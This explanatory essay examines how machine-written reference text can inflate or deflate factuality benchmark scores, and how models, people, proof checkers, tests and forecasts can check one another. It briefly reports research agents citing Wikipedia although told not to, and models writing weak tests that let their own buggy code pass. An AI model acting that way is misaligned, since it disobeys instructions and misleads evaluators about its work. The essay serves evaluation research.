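Min and colleagues count a claim as "supported" if it agrees with a chosen source, whether or not it is true. They used Wikipedia as of April 1, 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, when language models could have written very little of it. The choice of source matters because the grading model grades poorly without one. ChatGPT gave its own biographies a score of 90% without the Wikipedia passages and 65% with them, which was much closer to the human result.

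Later tests replaced Wikipedia with web search to cover more subjects. SAFE, a 2024 method that researchers still use, sends Google search queries for each claim and has a model judge the claim from the short extracts on the results page. One of its successors, FaStFact, runs fewer searches by letting the grading model settle some claims from its own confidence, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), so the model itself is the reference for those claims.

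*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Models must cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, which is graded separately, the grader searches the web in up to five rounds and can open whole pages and PDFs. It checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of these checks on about 30% of its claims even when it could search the web.

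HalluHard's ground truth therefore comes largely from documents that the tested model chose. The two checks would catch an invented or misreported source, but a model could pass both while accurately reporting a false statement from a machine-written page.

### How much a score can rise

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 150 are false, and a grader checks each against one passage. With a perfect reference, the score is 85%. Suppose instead that 5% of the passages are machine-written, and that half of the machine-written passages used to check false claims repeat the falsehood. The grader then wrongly accepts 150 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.75 claims on average, and the score rises to about 85.4%. If 40% of the passages are machine-written, as might be true of obscure recent subjects, the grader accepts 30 false claims and the score rises to 88%.

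The average share of machine-written references can understate their effect on scores, because they are probably most common on the subjects where models make more mistakes. Suppose 800 of the claims concern well-documented subjects and 40 of those are false, while the other 200 concern obscure subjects and 110 of those are false. Machine-written passages still make up 5% of all references, but all 50 are about the obscure subjects, where they make up a quarter of the references. The grader now accepts about 14 false claims instead of four, and the overall score is 86.4%. On the obscure subjects alone, the score rises from 45% to 52%.

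Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, found this kind of concentration in the pages that AI search tools cite. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and ran the detector Pangram on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract. Pangram classified about 16% of these pages as machine-written. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 24% of all citations but had 3% of the machine-written pages. If the pages they tested were typical of all cited pages, about 2% of the citations to those 25 sites led to machine-written text, compared with about 20% of the citations to all other sites.

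The assumption that half the machine-written passages repeat the falsehood is a guess. Half may be too high for a model that answers from memory, because a passage can be right, or wrong in a different way. Models often choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests, but free text allows many more wrong answers. Half may be too low for a model that searches the web, because it can copy a false claim from a page that the grader later finds, and its answer then matches the grader's source.

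Human mistakes can cause this too. In 2023 the search tool Perplexity wrote that the film *Kick* had brought the producer Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a debut director. The same claim appeared in Wikipedia, with a citation to a news article that did not support it. Human checkers noticed the error because a table elsewhere in Wikipedia correctly listed one award. FActScore assumes that its reference contains no such contradictions.

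### True claims marked false

A wrong or incomplete passage can also make a true claim look false. In the example, 850 of the 1,000 claims are true. If 40% of the passages are machine-written and a tenth of those lead the grader to reject a true claim, the model loses credit for 34 true claims. It gains credit for only 30 shared falsehoods, so its score falls to 84.6%. The two effects cancel out when about 9% of the machine-written passages cause such rejections, whatever share of all passages is machine-written, because both effects grow in proportion to that share.

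The break-even point is much lower for a more accurate model. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, the score falls once machine-written passages cause the test to reject more than about 0.5% of the true claims checked against them. Fan and colleagues report this level of accuracy for models in the GPT-5 family, which made false claims only about 1% of the time on LongFact, a widely used set of questions about well-documented subjects. Machine-written references may therefore lower the best models' scores on such questions while raising those of weaker models.

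Human-written references cause the same error when they leave something out. Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and searched the rest of the web for them. Three had support elsewhere, including one about a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention. SAFE can reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote that the search extract does not show.

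### Simulations with translations and news articles

The closest experiments are two simulations in which Huang and colleagues replaced human-written reference text with machine-written text. The first used Flores, a benchmark of sentences from English Wikipedia with translations into many languages. They kept the English sentences but replaced the reference translations in 11 languages with translations by GPT-4o-mini, then scored three older translation systems against both the human and the machine references.

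Most scores rose. In French, one system, NLLB, went from 87.0 to 96.8 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference. Another system, from the Helsinki-NLP project, went from 88.4 to 89.4, so NLLB overtook it. The systems' translations were the same in both comparisons. The scores probably rose because machine translations resemble one another in wording, even when none of them is wrong.

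The reversal does not appear on BERTScore, which compares meaning more than exact wording. Both systems also gained on that measure in all 11 languages, but neither overtook the other in any of them, and Helsinki-NLP stayed ahead in French. The BLEU score of a third system, mT5, fell from 68.3 to 65.9 in French, an exception to the rise. The exact BLEU figures need some caution because the paper's text and table differ. For mT5 in German, the text gives a rise from 30.2 to 44.2, while the table gives a rise from 71.5 to 80.1.

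The second simulation tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers questions using passages that a search program finds. Huang and colleagues had language models write multiple-choice questions about articles from Wikinews, a news site related to Wikipedia. They then had models revise every article, and compared answers based on the original and revised texts. The table combines their results for five years of news, for which GPT-4o-mini answered 1,857 questions that it had also written. It got 75% right without seeing either version of the article.

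| Text supplied to the model | Retrieved passages | Full article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 96% |
| Revised by GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 96% |
| Revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 88% |
| Revised by Gemini 3 | 84% | 93% |

Revision by GPT-4o-mini barely changed scores, while revision by Gemini 1.5 Flash lowered them by five to eight points. GPT-4o-mini helped write the questions, but that does not explain the difference, because the Gemini revisions also scored worst on questions that Gemini had written.

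The revised articles often lacked details. One changed "March 11, 2021" to "March 2021", and another left out the type of aircraft that had helped rescue a ship's crew. In a factuality test, such gaps would make true claims look unsupported. The simulation therefore provides some evidence for that error. It doesn't measure how often machine-written pages repeat another model's falsehoods, because the revising models started from accurate human articles.

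Both simulations were extreme because they replaced all of the reference translations or news articles. If the effects grow in proportion to the share replaced, the 1% influence that Huang and colleagues estimated for some Wikipedia categories would raise NLLB's French score by about 0.1 points and lower accuracy with Gemini's full articles by less than 0.1 points. On the same assumption, the French ranking would reverse once about 16% of the reference translations came from GPT-4o-mini. Edits to Wikipedia are unlikely to cause this, because they would change the English sentences rather than the French translations, but a benchmark's builders could easily cause it by using a model to translate.

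Nobody has published a measurement of how machine-written references affect scores on a factuality benchmark in current use. Huang and colleagues did not test one, and Allaham and Diakopoulos counted machine-written pages without measuring whether they changed any scores. Researchers could test this directly by grading the same answers twice, once against current pages and once against versions from before ChatGPT. People would then check the claims that received different verdicts, since some verdicts would differ only because the facts had changed.

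### Fresh articles and human-written articles

Benchmark builders have good reason to use recent texts, because a model may have memorised older ones. *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The agents write articles on 100 subjects, and a grader compares the results with Wikipedia articles created between March 1 and December 1, 2025, after the training cutoffs of most of the models tested.

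Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts a list of facts from each Wikipedia article and checks how many of them the agent's article contains. The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, covered 31% of the facts. A separate measure counts the agent's statements that contradict Wikipedia, which made up 8% to 25% of the total. If Wikipedia is wrong, an agent that found the correct fact gets no credit for it, and its statement may be counted as a contradiction.

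The articles' creation dates protect the benchmark from memorisation, but they also make the articles more likely to contain machine-written text. Editors created the articles when machine-written submissions were common and English Wikipedia had not yet banned such text. Wang and colleagues treat the articles as the work of human experts and describe no check for machine-written text.

Their selection should have removed most of the problem. All 100 are Good Articles, which have passed a Wikipedia editor's review for accuracy, sourcing and neutrality. Only 304 articles from those nine months qualified, and Wang and colleagues favoured the ones with the most references. But even a few machine-written articles could affect a close ranking. If there were five among the 100 and an agent covered 50% of their facts instead of 30%, its average would rise by one point, and the best two agents are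 about 1.5 points apart.

The conflict between wanting recent references and wanting human-written ones is less serious for tests like FActScore, which measure what a model knows. A model that learned a fact from Wikipedia during training knows that fact, so an old reference works well. Old references work less well for tests of research skills, because an agent could write about an old subject from memory without doing research.

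Using a recent article as the reference does not stop agents from copying it during the test, either. Wang and colleagues told the agents not to use Wikipedia, but 34% of Perplexity's statements and 23% of Gemini 3 Pro's cited the reference article. The researchers excluded those statements when they calculated coverage.

### Choosing a safer reference

The simplest remedy is to use a dated snapshot. Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, so an evaluator can check claims about older events against text from before November 2022. A fixed version also makes results easier to reproduce, which is why *IUQ* (2026), a study of models' uncertainty, used Wikipedia instead of Google to check answers to 50 LongFact questions. An old snapshot cannot confirm anything that happened later, so an evaluator could choose newer sources by hand for claims the snapshot doesn't cover.

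Checking several sources helps if they are independent. In the example with 40% machine-written passages, a single passage supports a false claim 20% of the time. If the grader takes a majority vote of three passages whose errors are independent, it accepts a false claim about 10% of the time, and the score falls from 88% to 86.6%. If all three pages copied the same text, the vote doesn't help. *Attacks by Content* (2025), which recommends fact-checking as a defence for AI agents, advises against relying on a single source but notes that misleading claims often recur. Obscure subjects may not have three independent pages.

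An evaluator could also exclude pages that a detector flags. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, and it failed to flag 31% of them. If it missed the same share of the machine-written passages in the example and flagged no others, excluding the flagged passages would lower the machine-written share from 40% to 17% and the score from 88% to 86.3%.

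Following citations back to primary documents is more thorough. HalluHard's grader does this when it opens a research paper to check a model's claims about it. In one case, a model cited a real paper about the benchmark SimpleQA as evidence that its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A grader that only confirmed the paper's existence would have missed the error.

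HalluHard's verdicts on whether a source supported a claim matched those of two human annotators 88% of the time, compared with 82% for SAFE. The comparison covered only about 120 claims from ten answers, so the difference is roughly seven claims. The annotators took around ten hours to do the same work, which shows why few evaluators check primary documents by hand.

For some claims, a primary document is a sound reference even if a model helped to write it. For example, a claim about what a court ruled or what a medical guideline recommends is true if the ruling or guideline contains it. HalluHard further reduces the risk from machine-written references by basing its research questions on papers published no later than 2023 and its medical questions on guidelines from before 2023. Biographies are harder to check this way because the only source for an obscure person's career may be a local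 newspaper article.

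## Whether models can vouch for models

To check whether a model grades reliably, evaluators often compare its grades with another model's. But the second model also needs checking, and if a third model checks it, the third needs checking too. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about human sources of belief, such as eyesight and memory. Much of their recent debate concerns an example involving a driver and her fuel gauge.

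### The driver who tests her fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the case of Roxanne's fuel gauge in 2000, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells it. The gauge is reliable, but Roxanne has no evidence of that. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also sees that the gauge reads "full", and concludes that it was right this time. She does the same at every reading until she has a long record with no errors, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

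Her conclusion is true, but most philosophers agree that she has not learned it this way, because she only compared the gauge with itself. Vogel called the procedure bootstrapping and used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Her gauge, her eyesight and her inductive reasoning are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified too.

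A more direct version of the mistake, which the philosopher Thomas Reid pointed out in the 18th century, is to ask a man whether he is honest. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, imagines an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes" and believes it. The answer doesn't help the visitor tell knights from knaves, since both would say "yes". If the three types are equally common, it does raise the probability that the islander is a knight from 33% to 40%, because half the fools would have said "no".

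### Knowledge that comes too easily

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem threatens any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable, not just reliabilism. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) examines an example in which Cohen is buying a red table for his son, who worries that it may be a white table under red light. Cohen could reply that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red light. The logic is valid, but a white table under red light would look the same. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

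*A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, a later chapter of McBride's book, adds probabilities to the example. Suppose that half of all tables are red and half are white, and that the light is red a third of the time. The probability of a white table under red light, which is what the son feared, is then one in six, or about 17%. A table looks red two thirds of the time, and a quarter of the tables that look red are white tables under red light. Seeing that the table looks red therefore raises the probability of what the son feared from about 17% to 25%.

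### What is wrong with the reasoning

One diagnosis is that Roxanne's test could not have shown the gauge to be unreliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this a no-lose investigation. The investigator starts with no justification for believing a claim, but she knows that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true and will not justify rejecting it. Titelbaum argues that no correct theory of justification allows such investigations.

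His example is a king who hears an unreliable rumour that his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he does not. The king will hear nothing that counts against the rumour whether or not it is true, so the stories cannot support it either.

Vogel had considered this diagnosis and offered a counterexample. A person who checks whether she is conscious can never get a negative result, yet the check seems perfectly good. Titelbaum replies that such a person always has justification for believing that she is conscious, so the case does not meet his definition.

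Other philosophers place the mistake at the beginning. White (2006) argues in *Problems for Dogmatism* that an appearance justifies a belief only if we have independent justification for rejecting the alternatives that would look the same. Barnett argues that nobody should trust a source about anything without prior reason to think it reliable. On his view, Roxanne went wrong on the first day, when she believed the tank was full.

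Cohen (2010) gives a subtler version in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. He imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and judging each to be the colour it appears. If he is entitled to take appearances at face value, then before seeing a card he is already entitled to believe that its apparent colour will match its real one. The reasoning contains no faulty step, but it gives him no more reason to trust his eyes than he had before.

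Vogel's solution was to ban using a rule to establish its own reliability. Cohen objects that the ban does not explain why a rule can establish its own perfect record but not its own reliability. If an oracle told him that a certain number of correct judgements in a row guaranteed good colour vision, he could know that he had made that many, but the ban would stop him from drawing the obvious conclusion that his colour vision was good. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reject a blanket ban on such reasoning and argue that modest restrictions are enough.

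An evaluator can use the main diagnoses without choosing between them. Titelbaum's diagnosis suggests asking, before a check begins, what result would count against the grader. White's and Barnett's suggest asking, before using a second model to check the first, what reason there is to trust the second.

### Circularity that nobody can avoid

If every source needs prior support, that support must come from another source, which needs support too. People have a limited number of sources, so they must eventually return to one they have already used. The ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion and concluded that we should suspend belief.

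Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, shows how quickly checking eyesight and the other senses becomes circular. If someone says there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, another person can confirm it by looking or by taking a photograph, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. Alston calls a source basic if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability must use premises from that same source. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are probably all basic.

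Alston calls an argument of this kind epistemically circular. Its premises do not include the conclusion that perception is reliable, but anyone who accepts them is already assuming that conclusion. He argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as perceptual beliefs do not need prior proof that perception is reliable. It cannot persuade anyone who really doubts perception, and nobody can justify all their assumptions at once.

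Alston later conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could use the same defence, since a reliable crystal ball's own record could also support its reliability. The argument therefore doesn't help an evaluator, who needs to tell good sources from bad ones.

A language model is not a basic source for most of the questions in today's benchmarks, so people can test it without circularity. A person can check a claim about a court ruling by reading the ruling, just as Roxanne could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. Eyesight cannot be tested this way, and James Van Cleve has argued that any theory of knowledge that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. If he is right, models might also be excused from a non-circular test, but that defence would be stronger for questions that people can judge only with a model's help.

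Titelbaum points out that philosophers have said very little about what makes the dipstick an independent check. For a single yes/no question, probability theory gives a fairly exact account of that independence.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a model's answer is 80% likely to be right, which means odds of 4 to 1. A reference then gives the same answer. Bayes' rule tells us how far to raise the odds:

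odds after agreement = odds before × (chance of agreement if the answer is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong)

If the reference is 90% accurate and its errors are independent of the model's, it agrees with 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the model's answer is right by nine, so odds of 4 to 1 become 36 to 1, or a 97% probability.

Now suppose that the reference is still 90% accurate, but the model makes all of the reference's mistakes too. Out of 100 answers, the model gets 20 wrong, and the reference makes the same mistake on ten of those. The reference therefore agrees with every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so its agreement only doubles the odds that an answer is right. If the reference is a copy of the model, it always agrees, and the odds stay the same.

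| Reference | Odds multiplied by | Answer right after agreement | Answer right after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 90% accurate | 9 | 97% | 31% |
| 90% accurate, all errors shared | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Copy of the model | 1 | 80% | Never disagrees |

The last row of the table shows bootstrapping. More readings did not help Roxanne, because multiplying the odds by one ten times leaves them unchanged. The table also illustrates Titelbaum's principle numerically. The probability averaged over agreement and disagreement must equal the original 80%, so agreement can raise it only if disagreement was possible and would have lowered it.

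When two of the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested agree, the probability that they are right rises from 92% to about 95%. It would rise to about 99% if their errors were independent, but their errors correlated at 0.56.

The calculation requires the reference's accuracy and the number of errors it shares with the model. An evaluator who estimates either figure by asking the same models is again using the models to validate themselves.

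Comparing a source with itself can still detect one kind of fault, inconsistency. Cohen notes that if the colours of objects seemed to keep changing, he would have a reason to distrust his eyes. Likewise, a model that gives different answers to the same question is wrong at least some of the time. But if red things always looked green to Cohen, he probably wouldn't notice during his test with the cards.

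### How thermometers improved without a true thermometer

The history of measurement gives more reason for hope. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang asks how scientists could have known that a thermometer was accurate before they had an accurate one to compare it with. A mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding evenly as it warms. To test whether it does, scientists would need to know the true temperature at each point, which would require another thermometer.

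Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings, even when their makers marked 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled, and divided the space between into equal parts. When a mercury thermometer made this way read 50, an alcohol one read about 44 and one filled with water about 26. At most one could be right, and their agreement at the two fixed points did not show which.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer was accurate, all thermometers of that type should agree, even if they differed in details that weren't supposed to matter. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, because the glass expanded too. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed closely, so Regnault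 preferred them.

Passing this test did not prove that air thermometers were accurate, since they could all have been wrong in the same way. But air thermometers could have failed it, as mercury ones did, and Roxanne's procedure lacked that possibility of failure.

Chang describes a longer process in which each standard helped to create a better one that then corrected it. People first trusted thermometers because they roughly matched the feeling of hot and cold. Later they trusted thermometers over that feeling, for example when lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. In the mid-19th century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Physicists could then estimate the small errors of air thermometers. They needed instruments with different faults and a way to trace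 disagreements to their causes, but they didn't need a perfect standard to begin with.

### What would have to differ between models

The parallel with thermometers holds only if models make mistakes for different reasons. Regnault changed the glass because glass could plausibly cause an error. Comparing models from different companies is a weaker test, because the companies may have trained them on many of the same web pages. If one model learned a false claim from a popular page and another learned it from a copy of that page, they would agree because they share an error, as two mercury thermometers made from the same glass might.

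Thermometers with different liquids had different faults because the liquids behaved differently, but language models can pick up one another's faults in training. Comparing a model's answer from memory with a calculation or a measurement would be more informative than comparing it with another model's answer, because calculations and measurements can fail for entirely different reasons.

The thermometer makers also had fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water, which they could reproduce in any laboratory once they had learned to control details such as air pressure. The nearest equivalent for models is a set of questions whose answers people have established without using a model. A model that answers those questions correctly may still be wrong on others, just as thermometers that agreed at 0 and 100 degrees could differ widely in between.

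Evaluators would also have to look for the cause when models disagree, as Regnault did when thermometers disagreed. Benchmark builders often keep the majority answer instead. If two of three models share a fault, a majority vote discards the third model's correct answer, and with it the evidence of the fault.

### Whether people are still an independent check

Human judgement seems like an obvious way to avoid relying on models to check models. People see, handle and remember things that never appeared in a model's training data, and their judgement can add information even when they are less accurate than the model. If a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and a person who is right 75% of the time independently agrees, the chance rises to 92%. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of online workers beat the model on the sentences it was least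 confident about.

But many people now get some of their information from models. Hiding the model's answer during labelling keeps annotators from anchoring on it, but a blind label can still contain something the annotator learned earlier from a chatbot. The annotator is then in Roxanne's position, even if the answer feels like ordinary knowledge.

Experimental evidence suggests that people can keep repeating an AI system's mistakes after they stop receiving its suggestions. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers judge images of tissue for signs of a made-up disease. Some saw suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, that were consistently wrong for one kind of image. When the suggestions stopped, these volunteers went on making the same mistake. The task was new to them, so people may be harder to mislead about things they already know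 well.

A human check is less valuable if even a little of the person's knowledge comes from the model. Suppose a person is 90% accurate and independent of the model, except on a certain share of questions where they remember the model's answer. The table shows how much their agreement then supports the 80% answer.

| Share of answers remembered from the model | Answer right after agreement |
|---|---|
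| None | 97% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 50% | 87% |

Someone who has never used a chatbot can also make the same mistakes as a model, as the people who misjudged the wagon in Studdiford and Lupyan's study did. A human label is therefore most useful when the annotator has looked at something the model did not rely on, such as the original document. A chatbot user who opens the document may be a better check than a non-user who answers from general knowledge.

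### How far one model can support another

How much one model's agreement supports another's answer depends on how accurate they are and how many errors they share. A weak reference with independent errors can give more support than a strong one with shared errors. For example, if a model has an 80% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, agreement from an independent reference that is 70% accurate raises that chance to 90%. Agreement from a reference that is 90% accurate, but wrong only when the model is also wrong, raises it to 89%.

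The strong reference is still better at finding mistakes. Out of 100 answers, it would reject ten, all of them wrong. The weak one would reject 38, only 14 of them wrong, and someone would have to sort through all 38.

Disagreement between current models is also more informative than agreement. By Hossain and colleagues' figures, a model has a 92% probability of being right. Agreement from a second model raises that by only three points, but disagreement lowers it to 50%. Two such models would disagree on about 6% of the questions and expose about 40% of each model's errors. Both models make the other 60%, so only a check with different faults could find them.

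## Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

Logic, a running program or a later event can settle some questions regardless of any model's judgement. People still have to decide exactly what such a check tests, and models can influence that decision.

### Proof checkers

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP a few hours apart. The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both formulas have many more terms, but a shortcut makes the determinant quick to compute. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

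Anthropic's paper proves that computing the permanent of a large n×n table by addition and multiplication takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, since n^k equals 2^(k log n). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof of VP≠VNP, the paper and a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In Lean, the author writes both the statement and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier results. Anthropic's Lean version has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A single invalid step would make the check fail,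 so it doesn't matter that a model wrote the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers this a much higher standard than journals normally apply.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If the Lean definition of a computation left out multiplication, it would be easy to prove that no computation produces the permanent, and Lean would accept the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily such mistakes happen, using a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, so the mistake would be noticed. A true statement that differs from the intended one is more dangerous because Lean can accept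 a proof of it.

In a Lean proof, people need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. Anthropic reports that when Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in August 2026, people wrote only the one-line goal, and a team of Claude agents wrote and proved all the intermediate statements. An error in one of those statements could have delayed the proof but could not have made a false theorem pass. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a separate program then confirmed that the finished theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. Rute (2025) wants more open problems to have a formal goal like this fixed in advance, but warns that the goal itself can be wrong.

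Some theorem statements are too long to check easily. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions. The statement of VP ≠ VNP should be easier to check because it mainly involves sums, products and a count of operations.

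Papers and their Lean files sometimes differ. Xena points out that of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed one, so the one step that Lean doesn't cover relied on a model's judgement.

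A Lean proof of the right statement doesn't show that the written argument is correct, because a model may change the argument while translating it into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. This matters for grading written proofs, but not for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

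Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. A second checker helps if different people wrote it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that two independently written kernels accepted the whole AI-assisted proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, but the kernels determined whether the proof passed.

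Written proofs without Lean code come with a weaker guarantee of correctness. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, none of which had a Lean version (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Proof checkers can also grade a benchmark without an answer key. The top system on Lean's formalization leaderboard has solved 264 problems. But proof checkers cover only questions that can be stated exactly in formal language, which limits them to mathematics and some properties of software.

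### Program tests

A program test runs code on an input and compares the output with the expected one. If the expected output is right, passing shows that the code works for that input.

Suppose a model writes a program to recognise leap years and wrongly treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The program will be wrong about 1900. If the same model writes the tests, it may leave out years like 1900 or list 1900 as a leap year, and the program will pass either way.

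Tests written by people can also be too weak. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examined HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. The researchers added about 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on the number of attempts allowed. They also found mistakes in 18 of the reference solutions. ChatGPT suggested some of the new inputs, but it did not decide which outputs counted as correct, because those came from solutions that the researchers had rewritten and checked.

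Other tests reject working code. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing bugs in real software, using the tests that its developers wrote for their own fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that its models often failed. At least 59% had tests that rejected working solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned.

Program tests are strongest when someone can specify what the code should do and check many varied inputs. They don't measure whether the code is easy for other people to read and change.

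### Later events

A forecaster cannot copy an answer that does not exist yet. The US National Hurricane Center measures the error in a forecast track as the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm paths better than the agency's official forecasts through September 6 of the 2026 season, by up to 30% at five days. The evidence is strong, but it covers only part of one season, and errors in successive forecasts of the same storm are not independent.

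Models can still influence the record of what happened. The center's specialists review the observations afterwards and determine each storm's track and strength. The position of a well-formed storm is usually clear from satellite images, but its wind speed is harder to establish because aircraft reach only some storms. For the others, forecasters estimate it from satellite images, partly with neural networks. A forecasting model that shared those networks' errors would seem more accurate on wind speed than it is.

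In ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, models estimate the probabilities of many kinds of future events. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) takes some of its forecasting questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices. A program writes each of these questions from a template and later reads the answer from the same data, so no model has to judge what happened. However, some of the data come from Wikipedia, where an error would become the official answer. Other questions come from prediction markets, whose operators decide the outcome. In the original design, ForecastBench scored forecasts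 on undecided market questions against the current market price, which is only the traders' opinion and may already reflect models' forecasts.

Daily Oracle, introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024), relies more on models because a language model writes both the questions and their answers from each day's news. The event determines the correct answer, but the answer key depends on the article being accurate and the model reading it correctly.

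Forecasts cover only events with a clear outcome by a known date. A question such as "Will the war end by June?" needs a rule on whether a ceasefire counts before anyone answers it. Evaluators also have to wait for the outcome, so a test of five-year forecasts would outlast several generations of models.

### Laboratory measurement

Physical measurements can settle questions about the present. To find a protein's shape, for example, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and record how the rays scatter. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, scores the predictions of programs such as AlphaFold against shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published.

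A predicted shape can still influence the measured one. To work out the shape, researchers need both the strength of each scattered ray and its phase (where the wave's peaks fall), but the detector records only the strength. They often take the missing phases from a similar shape, which may now be an AlphaFold prediction, and then adjust that shape to fit the data. The final shape can keep some of the prediction's errors.

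Since 1992, crystallographers have had a partial safeguard, which is to set aside a small share of the X-ray measurements, typically 5% to 10%, and test the finished molecular shape against them. If that shape still contains serious errors from the one they started with, it will usually fit these measurements poorly. Such checks can be used for anything an instrument can measure, but each new answer may take months of laboratory work.

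### Dated archives

People wrote nearly all the text published before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, which makes it valuable as a reference and as a control for AI-text detectors. The programmer John Graham-Cumming compares it with low-background steel, made before the first nuclear explosions. Laboratories salvaged such steel from old ships for sensitive instruments because newer steel contained traces of radioactive material.

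A date printed on a web page proves little, because the site's owner can change it. A copy that someone else has kept since that date, such as a capture in the Internet Archive or a printed book in a library, is better evidence. An archive can also publish a file's hash, a short code that is calculated from the file and would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single letter. The company Surety has printed such codes in *The New York Times* since 1995. A hash proves only that the file existed when the hash was published, so publishing one now cannot prove that the file existed in 2022.

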